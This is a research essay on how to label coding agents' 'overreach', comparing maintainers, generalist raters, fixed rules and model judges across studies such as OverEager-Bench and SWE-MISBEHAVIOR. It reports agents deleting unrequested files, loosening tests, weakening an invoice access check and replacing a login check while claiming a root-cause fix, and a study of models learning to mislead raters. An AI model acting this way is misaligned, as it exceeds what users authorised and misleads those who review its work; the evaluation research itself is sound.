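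Many objections also never appear in the log. Among the overreach episodes whose resolution Tang and colleagues could see, the developer took over the work in 13.3%, the highest share for any kind of failure. They suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to put back, and a developer who does so without comment leaves no written objection to count. Some products have a "Dislike" button, which captures a few of these cases. *Wink*'s category of "unrequested changes" comes from such sessions and includes edits that the user had to revert.

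Requesters differ in how much independence they give agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how independently they let agents work on 11 kinds of task, from planning to documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between kinds of task explained 2.1%. Independence isn't the same as scope, but a person who lets an agent work alone on everything probably authorizes more with the same request than one who checks each step. If the rater isn't the requester, the label is therefore partly a guess about which kind of person wrote the request.

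### When project knowledge is worth paying for

Maintainers are scarce. METR's four maintainers covered only three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified and 95 of its 500 tasks, and a labelling project with patches from hundreds of repositories could not match even that coverage. It makes sense to use maintainers only where their knowledge can change the label.

When a test or a search can settle a dispute, an outside professional with the repository, the conversation and the command log can judge it. A maintainer would reach the same answer faster. When the dispute is over what the request meant, the requester is the person to ask, preferably before they see the patch.

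A maintainer is worth paying for when the label depends on an unwritten rule or a forgotten reason. Typical cases are a new package, a change to a shared function, a disabled check or a deleted test that seemed to duplicate another one. Maintainers are also necessary for any claim about what projects accept, since outsiders can only predict that. It is cheaper to pay a maintainer for an afternoon to write down the project's conventions and have outsiders apply them to every patch from that project. This will miss any rule the maintainer forgets to mention, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the maintainer's advantage it preserves.

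The 68% baseline is a strong reason not to treat one maintainer's verdict as the truth. In its scaling, METR in effect assumes that a maintainer rejects 32% of mergeable patches and never accepts a bad one. On that assumption, about 58% of the agent patches that passed the tests were mergeable, and roughly three in ten of the maintainers' rejections were of mergeable patches.

Adding maintainers would reduce wrongful rejections only modestly. If three maintainers judged each patch independently, each with the same 32% chance of rejecting a mergeable one, a majority would still reject 24% of mergeable patches. In practice their objections would overlap, which would bring the figure closer to 32%.

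A graded question seems to lose less information than a yes-or-no one. METR also asked maintainers how close each patch was to being mergeable. On average they put the gold patches at about 90%, and around 85% of the gold patches scored at least 80%. So in many cases the maintainers who refused a gold patch thought it was nearly mergeable and wanted something small changed. A graded scale for overreach, such as the draft 0-to-3 scale, would keep the same kind of information.

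The 68% also measures willingness to merge, which depends on much besides scope. Maintainers might agree more about scope than about merging, or less. Two maintainers of one project could find out in a few days by labelling the same 50 patches for scope, with some merged human patches mixed in. Without such a check, a maintainer's labels are good enough to compare agents or estimate a rate against a human baseline, but a single label isn't enough to decide whether a particular patch went too far.

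## What generalist raters can and cannot label

Maintainers are scarce and outside developers are expensive, so anyone who needs thousands of patches labeled will be tempted to use generalist raters. Generalists can answer some questions about scope as well as a developer can, but they have to guess on others, and they probably guess wrong in predictable ways.

### Questions that need no programming

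Suppose the shop's owner writes, "Fix the crash when the date field is empty, and leave the checkout page alone." The agent fixes the crash, but it also edits the checkout page and deletes a spreadsheet of last year's orders. A generalist who has the request and a list of changed and deleted files can label both actions as out of scope, because the owner ruled out the checkout edit and never mentioned the spreadsheet. A developer might add that the checkout edit was harmless, but it would still be out of scope.

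Some limits sound just as simple but are harder to check. If the owner had written, "Don't change how prices are calculated," a list of changed files wouldn't show whether the agent obeyed, because the agent might have edited a rounding function that the price calculation uses. Someone would have to read the code or compare prices before and after the change. Judging whether a fix needed a refactoring is harder still, since the rater has to imagine the fix without the refactoring.

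The most worrying patches are small and come with a good explanation. Suppose the request is "Some customers can't open their invoices," and the agent makes this edit:

```diff
 def can_view(invoice, user):
-    return invoice.customer == user
+    return user.logged_in
```

The agent reports that it "relaxed an overly strict check so that customers can open their invoices". That is true, but any logged-in customer can now open everyone else's invoices. A generalist sees one changed line, in a function with a relevant name, and an explanation that matches the request.

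The table lists my predictions, not findings, about the mistakes generalists would make when they see the request, the diff and the agent's explanation.

| Edit | What stands out to a generalist | Likely label | Better label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `parse_date` needs a country, so a dozen files change | Many files for one complaint about dates | Overreach | In scope |
| A needed package update rewrites the lock file | Hundreds of unreadable lines | Overreach | In scope |
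| The agent fixes the cause in a different file from the symptom | A file that seems unrelated | Overreach | In scope |
| The delivery-fee test now accepts any fee of zero or more | A few changed characters | In scope | Overreach |
| Any logged-in customer can open any invoice | One line and a sensible reason | In scope | Overreach |

A plain description of the effect would fix most of these errors. Almost anyone would object if told that "any customer can now open any other customer's invoices", but someone who understands the code has to write that description.

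### Pooling several generalists

The usual argument for generalists is that several together can match an expert. In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested this on five language tasks, collecting ten labels per item through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small payments.

In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for emotions such as anger and fear, and for how positive or negative they were. On average, a single expert's scores correlated at 0.58 with those of the other experts, compared with 0.43 for a single worker. Averaging the scores of four workers was enough to match one expert. The number needed ranged from two workers for anger to nine for surprise, and for fear even ten fell slightly short.

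In another task, workers chose the meaning of "president" in 177 passages. Their majority vote differed from the expert label only once, when the expert label wrongly identified Egypt's president as the head of a company.

Pooling worked because the workers already understood headlines and the word "president", so their mistakes were mostly random and cancelled out. If each rater has a 70% chance of labelling a patch correctly, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But if a patch misleads most people and each rater has only a 40% chance, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. The lock file in the table would mislead most generalists in the same way, so hiring more of them would only make the wrong label look more certain.

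More recent results are less encouraging even for tasks that need no special knowledge. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had three Mechanical Turk workers judge whether each of 400 short texts was consistent with a source text. The workers' agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.07. Two experts reached 0.49 working separately and 0.85 after discussing their disagreements.

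The experts, who were two of the paper's authors, also labelled different texts from the workers. They saw 222 texts on which a model's answer conflicted with the existing label, and these were presumably harder than average. On the workers' texts of that kind, kappa was about zero. The fairest comparison is therefore between the experts' kappa of 0.49 and the workers' kappa of about zero, which is still a large gap.

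In a very similar task from Snow and colleagues, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and a vote of ten matched the expert labels on almost 90% of pairs. Nahum and colleagues used only three workers, and their texts may have been harder. They also deliberately hired workers with minimal qualifications, although they threw out many careless answers. Workers who had labelled more items did better. So raters may not need to know programming to answer a question such as "Did the agent break a stated limit?", but they still need to be attentive and to have practised on examples.

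The wording of the question matters at least as much. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 political science studies. Its three authors, all doctoral students in political science, labelled 100 texts per task without task-specific training or discussion. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on whether a text concerned taxes and −0.02 on whether it used emotive rhetoric. "Did the agent delete a file the user never mentioned?" resembles the tax question, and "Did the agent go too far?" is closer to the rhetoric question.

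Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the students less than recent models did. The workers disagreed most on the texts that had split the students, so extra votes are unlikely to settle the label for a patch whose request is unclear. On one task, the students wrote more precise definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again, and their agreement rose from an alpha of about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new rules themselves and had already seen the texts, so outside raters would probably gain less from clearer instructions.

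### Plausible code also misleads programmers

Generalists let some harmful patches through, and experiments on related tasks suggest that programmers often miss them too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when raters make mistakes in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people rate highly. For the programming part, the raters were ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. They had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem, and could write tests and run the code.

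In a pilot, the students mostly relied on two or three simple tests. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for the students' approval. The training barely changed how often the model's programs were correct. But on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, students approved 47.9% of its programs after training, up from 29.6% before.

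The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540, so they had not become lazier. But these programs were harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them.

The study is from 2024 and used a model that is tiny by current standards. The students judged whether self-contained programs were correct, not whether patches stayed in scope, and Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different skill. The result still matters for training an agent on overreach labels, because if raters consistently approve a certain kind of overreach, training will reward the agent for it. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, its wrong programs misled people far less often. That is a reason to check a sample of approved patches much more thoroughly than the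 raters did.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers. They were shown short functions, each with a model-written assertion about its result. The participants recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both.

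For a function that returned the items two lists had in common, about 92% of participants recognized the correct assertion, but only 10% caught the incorrect one. A majority vote among three such programmers would catch the incorrect assertion about 3% of the time, so pooling judgments can fail with programmers as well.

These figures don't apply directly to loosened tests. In this experiment, an assertion was incorrect if it rejected some valid result, whereas a loosened test accepts results it should reject. The delivery-fee test that accepts any fee of zero or more would have counted as correct but incomplete. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described the function, and for correct assertions these ratings had a correlation of only 0.18 with the share of planted bugs the assertion could detect. Programmers apparently have only a limited ability to tell strong checks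 from weak ones.

Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. That doesn't show that generalists would do as well, because everyone in the experiment could read Python and most had between one and ten years of experience. With 86 participants, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest difference. The result does suggest that paying for extra years of experience may gain little on this kind of question. Cynthia, Das and Roy likewise found no significant difference between the review comments of core and peripheral developers.

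Participants who caught an incorrect assertion took an average of 123 seconds, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted one. The slower participants may just have been more careful, but a project can at least avoid paying raters by the patch, which rewards speed.

Comments describing the assertion did not improve accuracy either. Accuracy was 54% when the comment left out part of what the assertion checked and 63% when there was no comment, a difference that could be chance. Accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with complete ones. Yet participants were more confident with an incomplete comment than with none.

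An agent's closing message about its patch is often an incomplete comment of this kind. A developer can compare the message with the diff, but a generalist cannot tell what it omits. Raters should therefore give a first verdict before reading the agent's explanation. Any summary for generalists should come from someone other than the agent, ideally with a script-generated list of changed files.

### Checking who can program

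A project that pays for developers needs to check that the people it recruits can program. In *Do you really code?* (2021), Danilova and colleagues tested screening questions on 249 people. Of those who only claimed to program, 42% scored lower than every participant whose skill the researchers had verified. In one good question, participants had to give the output of a short loop in pseudocode. About 94% of programmers got it right, compared with 7% of non-programmers.

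Poor screening would also hide some of any difference between developers and generalists. Suppose, as an invented example, that real developers catch 60% of loosened tests and generalists catch 30%. If 42% of the "developers" are no better than generalists, the developer group will catch about 47%, and the measured gap will shrink from 30 points to 17. The project team might then conclude that expertise hardly matters.

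Chatbots have made the 2021 questions much less useful. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024) points out that non-programmers can now use ChatGPT to answer typical screening questions quickly. *What Motivates Whom?* (2026) still used questions from the 2021 set, including one on little-known programming languages that isn't among the six Danilova and colleagues recommended. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) showed its code as images because ChatGPT limits image queries on free accounts, though people determined to cheat could still get around this.

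*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) screened candidates more strictly. They completed a programming task, answered a critical-thinking question and described a problem they had solved at work or elsewhere. The researchers then used ChatGPT to look for AI-written answers, though it isn't clear how reliably it can spot them. At the other extreme, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (2025) relied on the recruitment site's own filters for JavaScript experience, first language and approval rate.

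The best screening task for overreach labels is probably a small version of the job. A candidate could share their screen, undo one edit in a real patch, run the tests and explain what changed. This is harder to fake than a quiz, and it tests the skill the labels depend on. Someone who fails can still work as a generalist rater.

Generalists need checks too, because a generalist could paste each patch into a chatbot and submit its verdict as their own. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting and added tests for bots. The project should also ask generalists whether they program, because some of them will be programmers.

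### Users who don't program

A better argument for generalists than their price is that people who can't program also use coding agents, and a rater who has never written code may understand their requests better than a developer would. For example, a developer may regard a new package as routine, while a shop owner may be alarmed that her website now depends on a company she has never heard of.

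Such users work very differently from professionals. The experienced developers in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) planned the agent's work, supervised it and kept control of the design. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of people who program mainly by conversing with a model, describes a user who wanted a diagram, felt unable to make it and expected the model to succeed completely. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), where participants built websites with coding agents, two said they felt no need to review the changes because they could preview the site.

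They still cared about overreach when they could see it. One participant complained that agents would "change somewhere unexpected or even destroy the original functions". In another participant's submission, the agent had added features the task didn't require, such as styling for a board.

Users who leave decisions to an agent can also still care about the result. Baumann and colleagues sorted the coding sessions in their collection by how the user behaved. Some users were "vague requesters", who left much unspecified and let the agent decide. But in sessions where users had left the coding to the agent, the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who kept correcting its work (36.7%). The users in the collection had chosen to record their work in public repositories, so few are likely to be complete beginners.

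One objection is that what these users expect and what the code needs are different labels. For example, the shop owner asks the agent to make the order button green, and the agent changes the colour in the file that styles every button on the site. A developer might approve, since the edit is one line in the place where button colours belong. The owner finds that her "Cancel order" button is green too, and correctly says she never asked for that. A generalist comparing screenshots would agree with her.

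Now suppose the agent also reorganizes the program's files and replaces the package that sends emails. The site looks and works the same, so the owner doesn't object, but she hasn't agreed to the changes either, because she doesn't know about them. Only someone who can read the code can tell that the green button required neither change. If her satisfaction counted as the label, an agent could make almost any change she can't see without being marked down for it.

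The objection is correct, but users' views still matter because scope depends on what the user authorized, and people who don't program mostly authorize results. They expect the button to turn green, the other pages to stay the same and their data to remain intact. Generalists can judge whether those expectations were met if they see the site before and after, along with a list of lasting effects such as deleted data, new accounts and new costs. A developer has to judge whether edits that don't show on the site were needed.

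The two verdicts will sometimes conflict. To show delivery times correctly for customers abroad, an agent might have to convert every stored date, which would surprise an owner who thought she had asked for a small change to one page. The request requires the conversion, so the conversion is within the implied scope, and the developer's label should decide whether it counts as overreach. The owner's surprise should still be labeled separately, because it shows that the agent should have asked before rewriting her records.

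Generalists may not be a close substitute for these users, though, because someone who has never run a shop or used a coding agent may not share the owner's expectations. It would be better to recruit people who use coding agents but can't program, and to ask them what they would expect from a request before showing them what the agent did.

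## Model judges and fixed rules

Studies of coding agents now cover thousands of runs, and paying developers or users to label them all would be expensive, so researchers automate most of their labels. They either write a fixed rule that checks the changed files or commands against a preset condition, or use a model judge that reads the request, the patch or the log and applies a written rubric.

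### How a fixed rule produces a label

Suppose the shop's owner writes, "Fix the crash when the date field is empty, and change nothing outside the `orders` folder." A script can record every file before the agent starts and again when it stops, list the differences and compare each one with the folder name:

```python
changed = files_that_differ(before, after)
outside = [f for f in changed if not f.startswith("orders/")]
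label = "overreach" if outside else "no breach found"
```

The rule gives the same answer every time, costs almost nothing to run and isn't affected by the agent's explanation. But it checks only one limit. An agent could rewrite every file in `orders` without triggering it, so the second label shouldn't be "in scope".

Rules work best when the task is so narrow that almost any change beyond it is unrequested. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks such as completing one function, deleting one file or running one function. It measured 11 kinds of misbehaviour, seven of them with rules. Some rules compare the code before and after the run, for example to see whether the agent changed a function's parameters. Others look for files the agent created, changed or deleted without being asked.

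Even these rules need some human judgement. Running a program can change files that the agent never meant to touch, so Do and colleagues ignored cache files and inspected other affected non-code files by hand. Claude Code left new files in 79% of the 200 runs where it had to run or test a function. In the 100 testing runs, a separate test script was allowed, so some of the files may have been legitimate. But at least 58 of the other 100 runs left a file that nobody had requested.

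Rules do badly when they check a proxy for what matters. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined why developers later modified code that agents had written, and compared two automated methods with 618 hand-assigned commit labels. Keyword rules reached a kappa of only 0.38 with the human labels, while three language models reached 0.69 to 0.72. The keyword rules also suggested that developers changed code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, for different reasons than human-written code, but neither the models nor the human labels confirmed this. A rule that flagged every patch with "refactor" in its message would have the same weakness.

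### OverEager-Bench

OverEager-Bench, Qu and colleagues' collection of 500 scenarios, has the most developed set of rules for overreach. Each scenario lists traps, which are conditions that indicate a forbidden action. A trap can check whether a file contains or lacks certain text, whether the agent ran a certain command, and whether a file appeared, changed or disappeared. Traps can combine these checks with "and", "or" and "not". They can also depend on how the agent used a command. For example, pushing code to a project's main branch may be forbidden when pushing it to a separate branch is fine. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap.

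In one scenario, the user asks the agent to fix a test of an administrator page that fails with the message "unauthorized". An agent in Claude Code replaced the login check with a placeholder comment, then reported that it had found and fixed the root cause. The trap for that function went off. A rater who relied on the agent's explanation could easily have accepted the patch.

The same traps apply to every product, so the results are easy to compare. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI were overeager in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model, and OpenHands in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% in OpenHands to 27.7% in Claude Code. Qu and colleagues also stored the record of each run, so they can apply a corrected rule without rerunning the agents.

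The full collection also weakens their finding about stated boundaries. The consent block had a 12-to-17-point effect in a smaller set of 76 scenarios, but when they varied the wording, files and other features together, requests with no boundary and those with an explicit one differed by only about 3 points on the two models they compared. The effect therefore depends heavily on the scenario.

Qu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs boundaries that somebody can list before the run, so it suits deleted files better than refactorings.

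### How far people agreed with the rules

Qu and colleagues had two people re-label 50 runs. The kappa of 0.73 measures agreement between these two annotators. The rules flagged 25 of the runs as overeager, and people agreed on 19 of them (precision 0.76). The rules caught every run that people considered overeager (recall 1.00). The published counts give a kappa of 0.76 between the rules and the human labels.

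The precision depends on how Qu and colleagues settled disagreements. They describe the human labels as a majority vote, but two annotators have no majority when they disagree, as they did on six runs. One flagged 15 runs and the other 19, so both flagged the same 14. Precision falls to 56% if only those 14 count and rises to 80% if a flag from either annotator is enough.

All six false alarms came from one kind of scenario, in which a trap went off because the record of files after the run was empty. A rule that flags text missing from a file will always go off if there is no file. Scenarios of this kind supplied about 15% of all flagged runs in Qu and colleagues' published breakdown. This mistake is easy to fix, because a script can check for an empty record before it applies any rule.

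The perfect recall is weak evidence that the rules caught all the overreach. The annotators saw the first 200 characters of the request, the rules' verdict, the names of any traps the agent had triggered and whether it had completed the task. They saw no log or patch, so they could hardly have found an action that the rules had missed. The sample also contained only 25 unflagged runs. Finding no misses among them is compatible with misses in as many as 11% of all unflagged runs. Since the rules left about nine runs in ten unflagged, they could have missed more overreach than they caught.

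Qu and colleagues describe one real blind spot, which is actions in places the record doesn't cover, such as a remote service. They also list cases in which the agent only talks about a forbidden action or asks permission for it. Those aren't misses for anyone labelling changes, and the user would want the agent to ask before disabling a security check.

### How a model judge produces a label

A model judge works in roughly four steps:

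1. A script collects the request, the repository's written rules, the patch and the command log, or shortens them if they are too long.
2. The prompt gives the model a rubric, such as the draft 0-to-3 scale for overreach, and asks for the lines or commands that support the verdict.
3. The model returns a label and a reason, often several times, and the script keeps the majority label.
4. People label a sample of the same cases without seeing the model's answers, and the project measures the agreement.

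The rubric needs an explicit question about unrequested edits. In the astropy-14182 case, a model reviewer looking for gaps prompted the extra edits.

Some judges can also run the code. In *SWE-Cycle*, Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026) use one that reviews a patch, runs it and scores each step from 0 to 2. They argue that fixed scripts reject valid solutions in an unexpected form and miss faults that the tests don't cover. Their judge assesses correctness, but a similar one could undo an edit, rerun the tests and report whether the fix still worked. It would need different instructions, because Guan and colleagues take the requirements partly from the official patch. A judge of overreach that did the same would treat every extra edit by the human developer as part of the request.

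The table shows what each method can be expected to catch.

| Kind of overreach | Fixed rule | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| File changed or deleted outside a stated limit | Catches it if the record covers every place the agent can write | Can catch it, but adds cost and mistakes |
| Package installed without a trace in the patch | Finds the command | Can also consider whether the task needed it |
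| Test loosened so that the patch passes | Often catches it by running the edited test on the old program | Can compare the assertion with the request |
| Unneeded refactoring in a file that the fix had to change | Can only undo the edit and rerun the tests | Can offer a verdict, as an outside developer would |
| Edit that breaks an unwritten convention | Misses it | Misses it unless past reviews in the prompt reveal the convention |

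### Judging stated limits

Model judges do well when the request says what the agent must not do. In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) added written requirements to 358 programming tasks from real repositories. A typical task might tell the agent to edit files in only one folder, reproduce the bug before fixing it and report the commands it ran. Where possible, they checked the 2,836 requirements with rules, such as a list of permitted paths or a maximum number of changed lines. For the rest, they gave a model judge a question, the condition for passing and an excerpt from the patch or log.

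To test the judge, they had five senior software engineers, each with 6 to 12 years of experience, label 480 items without seeing its verdicts. The engineers agreed well with one another (kappa 0.83), and the judge agreed almost as well with their majority label:

| Type of item | Kappa between judge and engineers |
|---|---|
| All 480 items | 0.78 |
| Items a rule could check, such as limits on which files to change | 0.86 |
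| Items that need simple interpretation | 0.79 |
| Items about the order of steps or conflicting priorities | 0.69 |

The judge and the engineers disagreed on about 51 items, mostly because the judge was more lenient. In 41% of the disagreements, the agent met only part of a requirement and the judge tended to pass it. In another 27%, the agent did the right things in the wrong order. In 19%, the agent acknowledged the requirement in its final report but didn't follow it. If the judge was too lenient in all of these cases, it overstated compliance on the sample by about 9 percentage points.

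The cases where the agent only claimed to comply matter most for overreach, because an agent may well write that it "kept the change minimal". Removing the agent's closing message from the judge's input is a simple precaution, and requiring the judge to cite a line of the patch or log for every pass would also help. Nobody seems to have tested whether either measure reduces the leniency.

Agents met only about two-thirds of the requirements on scope and the size of changes, so the models tested, which newer ones have since replaced, often broke stated limits. The test does not show how well a judge infers unstated limits. To check a stated limit such as "only change files in this folder", an engineer or a model only has to compare the patch with the sentence. Judging implied scope is more like judging whether an issue makes clear what is wanted, and OpenAI's trained developers agreed poorly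 on that.

### Judging rare violations

Do and colleagues used model judges for the four kinds of misbehaviour that their rules couldn't cover. Three annotators with experience in AI research labelled 200 runs, and their majority label served as the reference. Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that Do and colleagues chose, compared with it as follows:

| What the judge had to decide | Raw agreement | Kappa |
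|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent read the necessary files and no others | 96.5% | 0.85 |
| Whether it followed the whole instruction | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Whether it changed the environment unnecessarily | 92.5% | −0.01 |
| Whether it used excessive resources | 93.5% | −0.02 |

The judge agreed with people no better than chance on environment changes, such as installing packages or switching to another version of the code, which are much closer to overreach than following the instruction is. However, Do and colleagues describe the agreement as strong on everything except following the instruction, where they attribute the judge's trouble to the length of the logs.

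Do and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the rarity of violations. Rarity does lower kappa, but it doesn't explain Gemini's errors. Gemini and the annotators disagreed on 15 of the 200 runs. The published figures for all three judges tested fit only if the annotators found a single environment violation, which Gemini missed while flagging 14 other runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 missed it too.

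One violation is far too few to show whether a judge can recognize violations. The 14 false alarms are more informative, and they cast doubt on some of the main results. For example, Do and colleagues relied on the same judge when they reported that one combination of agent and model compromised its environment in 53% of runs.

The instructions may explain some of the false alarms. The judge's prompt and the annotators' guidelines both count a change only if the task didn't call for it, and both list package installation as an example. But only the guidelines exclude ordinary file changes, which other measures cover. An agent may need to install a package before it can run a function, so a judge that looks only at the install command would flag ordinary work. The prompt should tell the judge to check whether the task could have been completed without the command.

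The choice of model mattered even with the same prompts. On whether the agent had read the right files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the annotators on 85% of runs, but their kappas were only 0.08 and −0.01, so giving every run the same answer would have scored about as well.

When overreach is rare, most runs in a random sample of 200 will be clean. A project would learn more by having people check every run the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes. Checking the flagged runs shows how many were flagged wrongly, and checking the sample of passed runs gives at least a rough idea of what the judge misses.

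### Very cheap labels

Oliva and colleagues, who had found manual labelling exhausting and unreliable, built SPICE, a tool that applies OpenAI's scales for issue clarity and tests. To judge an issue, a model receives its text and a checklist based on the reasons OpenAI's developers wrote. To judge the tests, another model also receives the gold patch and a summary of the repository's code. Each model runs three times, and SPICE keeps the majority label.

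Labelling 1,000 tasks with SPICE costs about $5.10 in model fees, nearly all of it for judging the tests. Oliva and colleagues estimate that human labels for the same number of tasks would cost about $100,000. They report 67% accuracy at identifying tasks that OpenAI's developers had labelled unsolvable. In their detailed results, which cover 110 tasks, the best model for each question matched the majority label of the three developers on 87.3% of issues and 68.5% of tests.

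By majority vote, OpenAI's developers considered roughly 87% of issues clear, so if the 110 tasks were typical, a program that called every issue clear would have scored about as well as SPICE did on issues. A program that called every task's tests adequate would have scored around 62% on tests. SPICE seems to do a little better than that, but with 110 tasks the difference could be chance.

Some of SPICE's apparent mistakes may be mistakes by the developers. SPICE judged the tests inadequate in 52 of 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, although all three developers had accepted the tests for each of those tasks. OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in at least 16% of the benchmark, so 52 tasks (21%) is plausible. The leading agents also solved these 52 tasks less often than the other tasks. If the developers' labels are unreliable, agreement with them can't show whether SPICE or the developers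 are right.

SPICE labels tasks rather than patches, so these figures don't measure how well a model recognizes overreach. The cost comparison still applies. At about $100 per task, labelling 200 cases by hand to check a judge would cost about $20,000, while the judge's fees would be about a dollar. A project that budgets only for model fees therefore leaves out nearly the whole cost of labels it can trust.

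### Several judges are not several opinions

Model labels are cheap enough that a team can use three judges and take the majority label, but this reduces errors only if the judges are wrong on different patches. Suppose each judge is wrong on 15 of 100 patches. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on only about 6. If all three are wrong on the same 15, the majority will be wrong on those 15 too, even though the judges agree on every patch.

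Agreement between judges is therefore a poor sign of accuracy. If two judges are each wrong on 15 of the 100 patches and their mistakes are unrelated, they should give the same yes-or-no verdict on about 75. If they agree on 92, they must both be wrong on the same 11 patches, and a vote will not correct those mistakes.

Model judges may make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and, within a project, usually read the same rubric and excerpt. If the excerpt leaves out the command that deleted a file, every judge will miss the deletion. Zhu and colleagues did not compare judges from different companies, so the leniency they found could be common to many models or peculiar to theirs.

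The three models in the commit study by Rahman and colleagues agreed with the human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other. This is a good reason to let one model replace one of two human labellers for that task, but not to count three models as three people. The models' kappas fell within 0.03 of one another, which could mean that they made the same mistakes or different mistakes equally often. To find out, a project has to count the cases that all three models got wrong.

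Judges can also differ widely. In the study by Do and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with the annotators about excessive resource use on only 48% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed on 98%. A vote among the three judges would have overruled DeepSeek on that question, but it would not have caught the only violation on the question about environment changes, which all three missed.

Running one model several times is still useful because it shows where its answers are uncertain. Oliva and colleagues checked 48 of SPICE's labels and measured how far the reasons from its three runs agreed. The agreement was 0.45 when people accepted SPICE's verdict on the tests and −0.059 when they rejected it. A project could therefore send cases with inconsistent answers to a person. Consistent answers would still need spot checks, since a model can make the same mistake in all three runs.

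### Who the judge agreed with

A kappa between a judge and "humans" depends on who those people were and what they could see. None of these studies used maintainers of the projects concerned as the reference:

| Automated label | Who supplied the reference | What they had in front of them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, Qu and colleagues | Two annotators of unstated background | The start of the request and the rules' own verdict |
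| Model judges, Do and colleagues | Three annotators with AI research experience | The request and the agent's log |
| Model judge, Zhu and colleagues | Five senior software engineers | The same question and excerpt as the judge |
| SPICE, main test, Oliva and colleagues | Professional Python developers | The issue, the gold patch, the tests and the repository |
| SPICE, second test, Oliva and colleagues | Four members of the team that had labelled tasks by hand | SPICE's verdict and reasons |
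| Model classifiers of commits, Rahman and colleagues | The researchers | The commits |

People who see the automated verdict first may go along with it. In SPICE's second test, the labellers accepted 93.5% of its verdicts on issue clarity and 60% of its verdicts on the tests. This effect probably inflated the first figure. The second is more informative, because the labellers rejected many verdicts even after reading SPICE's reasons. Zhu and colleagues hid the verdicts, which makes their comparison the most convincing of the six, but their engineers saw only excerpts, so a misleading excerpt would have misled both the engineers and the judge.

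High agreement with outside engineers is also a limited guide to agreement with a maintainer. Zhu and colleagues' judge matched their engineers on 89% of items. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the engineers would match a maintainer on 75% of yes-or-no labels. The judge would match the maintainer on 86% if its 11% of disagreements with the engineers all fell on items where the engineers differed from the maintainer, and on 64% if none did. A judge that copied the engineers perfectly would match the maintainer on 75%.

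## Testing whether expertise changes the labels, and dividing the work

A team that checks its model judge against developers' labels assumes those labels are better than cheaper ones from generalists. It can test that assumption on a couple of hundred patches before it spends most of its budget.

### A comparison that separates skill from information

To separate programming skill from knowledge of the project, the comparison below gives every rater the same material, then gives half of them a note on the project's conventions to see how much of the disagreement the note removes:

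1. The team collects 200 agent patches from 20 or more projects. A maintainer of each project writes half a page on its conventions, such as whether a bug fix needs a changelog entry. The maintainers write without seeing the patches, so that they can't slip the answers into the notes.
2. Every rater receives the same request, conversation, diff and command log, and a working copy of the repository.
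3. The team picks half of the developers and half of the generalists at random and gives them the notes. Nobody labels the same patch twice. The model judge labels every patch with the note and, in a separate run, without it.
4. Raters say separately whether each edit was requested, needed and acceptable, and the first two answers decide the overreach label.
5. At least two developers and two generalists label each patch with the note, and as many label it without, so that the team can also compare raters of the same kind.

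The note should hardly affect the answers about what the user requested. If it does, raters are probably letting their view of what the project would accept influence those answers. If generalists with the note still disagree with developers, but only about what the fix needed, the labeling team can hire developers for that question alone.

In an invented example, the developers flag 40 of the 200 patches as overreach, and for simplicity the note doesn't change their labels. The generalists' labels compare with theirs as follows:

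| | Generalists without the note | Generalists with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by generalists | 70 | 50 |
| Flagged by both groups | 30 | 34 |
| Flagged by developers only | 10 | 6 |
| Flagged by generalists only | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged by neither | 120 | 144 |
| Agreement | 75% | 89% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 59% | 65% |
| Kappa | 0.39 | 0.69 |

The half-page note on changelogs removes 28 of the 50 disagreements. The note doesn't teach programming, so most of the gap came from missing information. Of the 28, 24 are patches that only the generalists had flagged, perhaps because they mistook a required changelog entry for an extra. If the generalists had simply become more lenient, they would also flag fewer patches, but they would miss more of the ones that developers flag. Their misses fall from 10 to 6.

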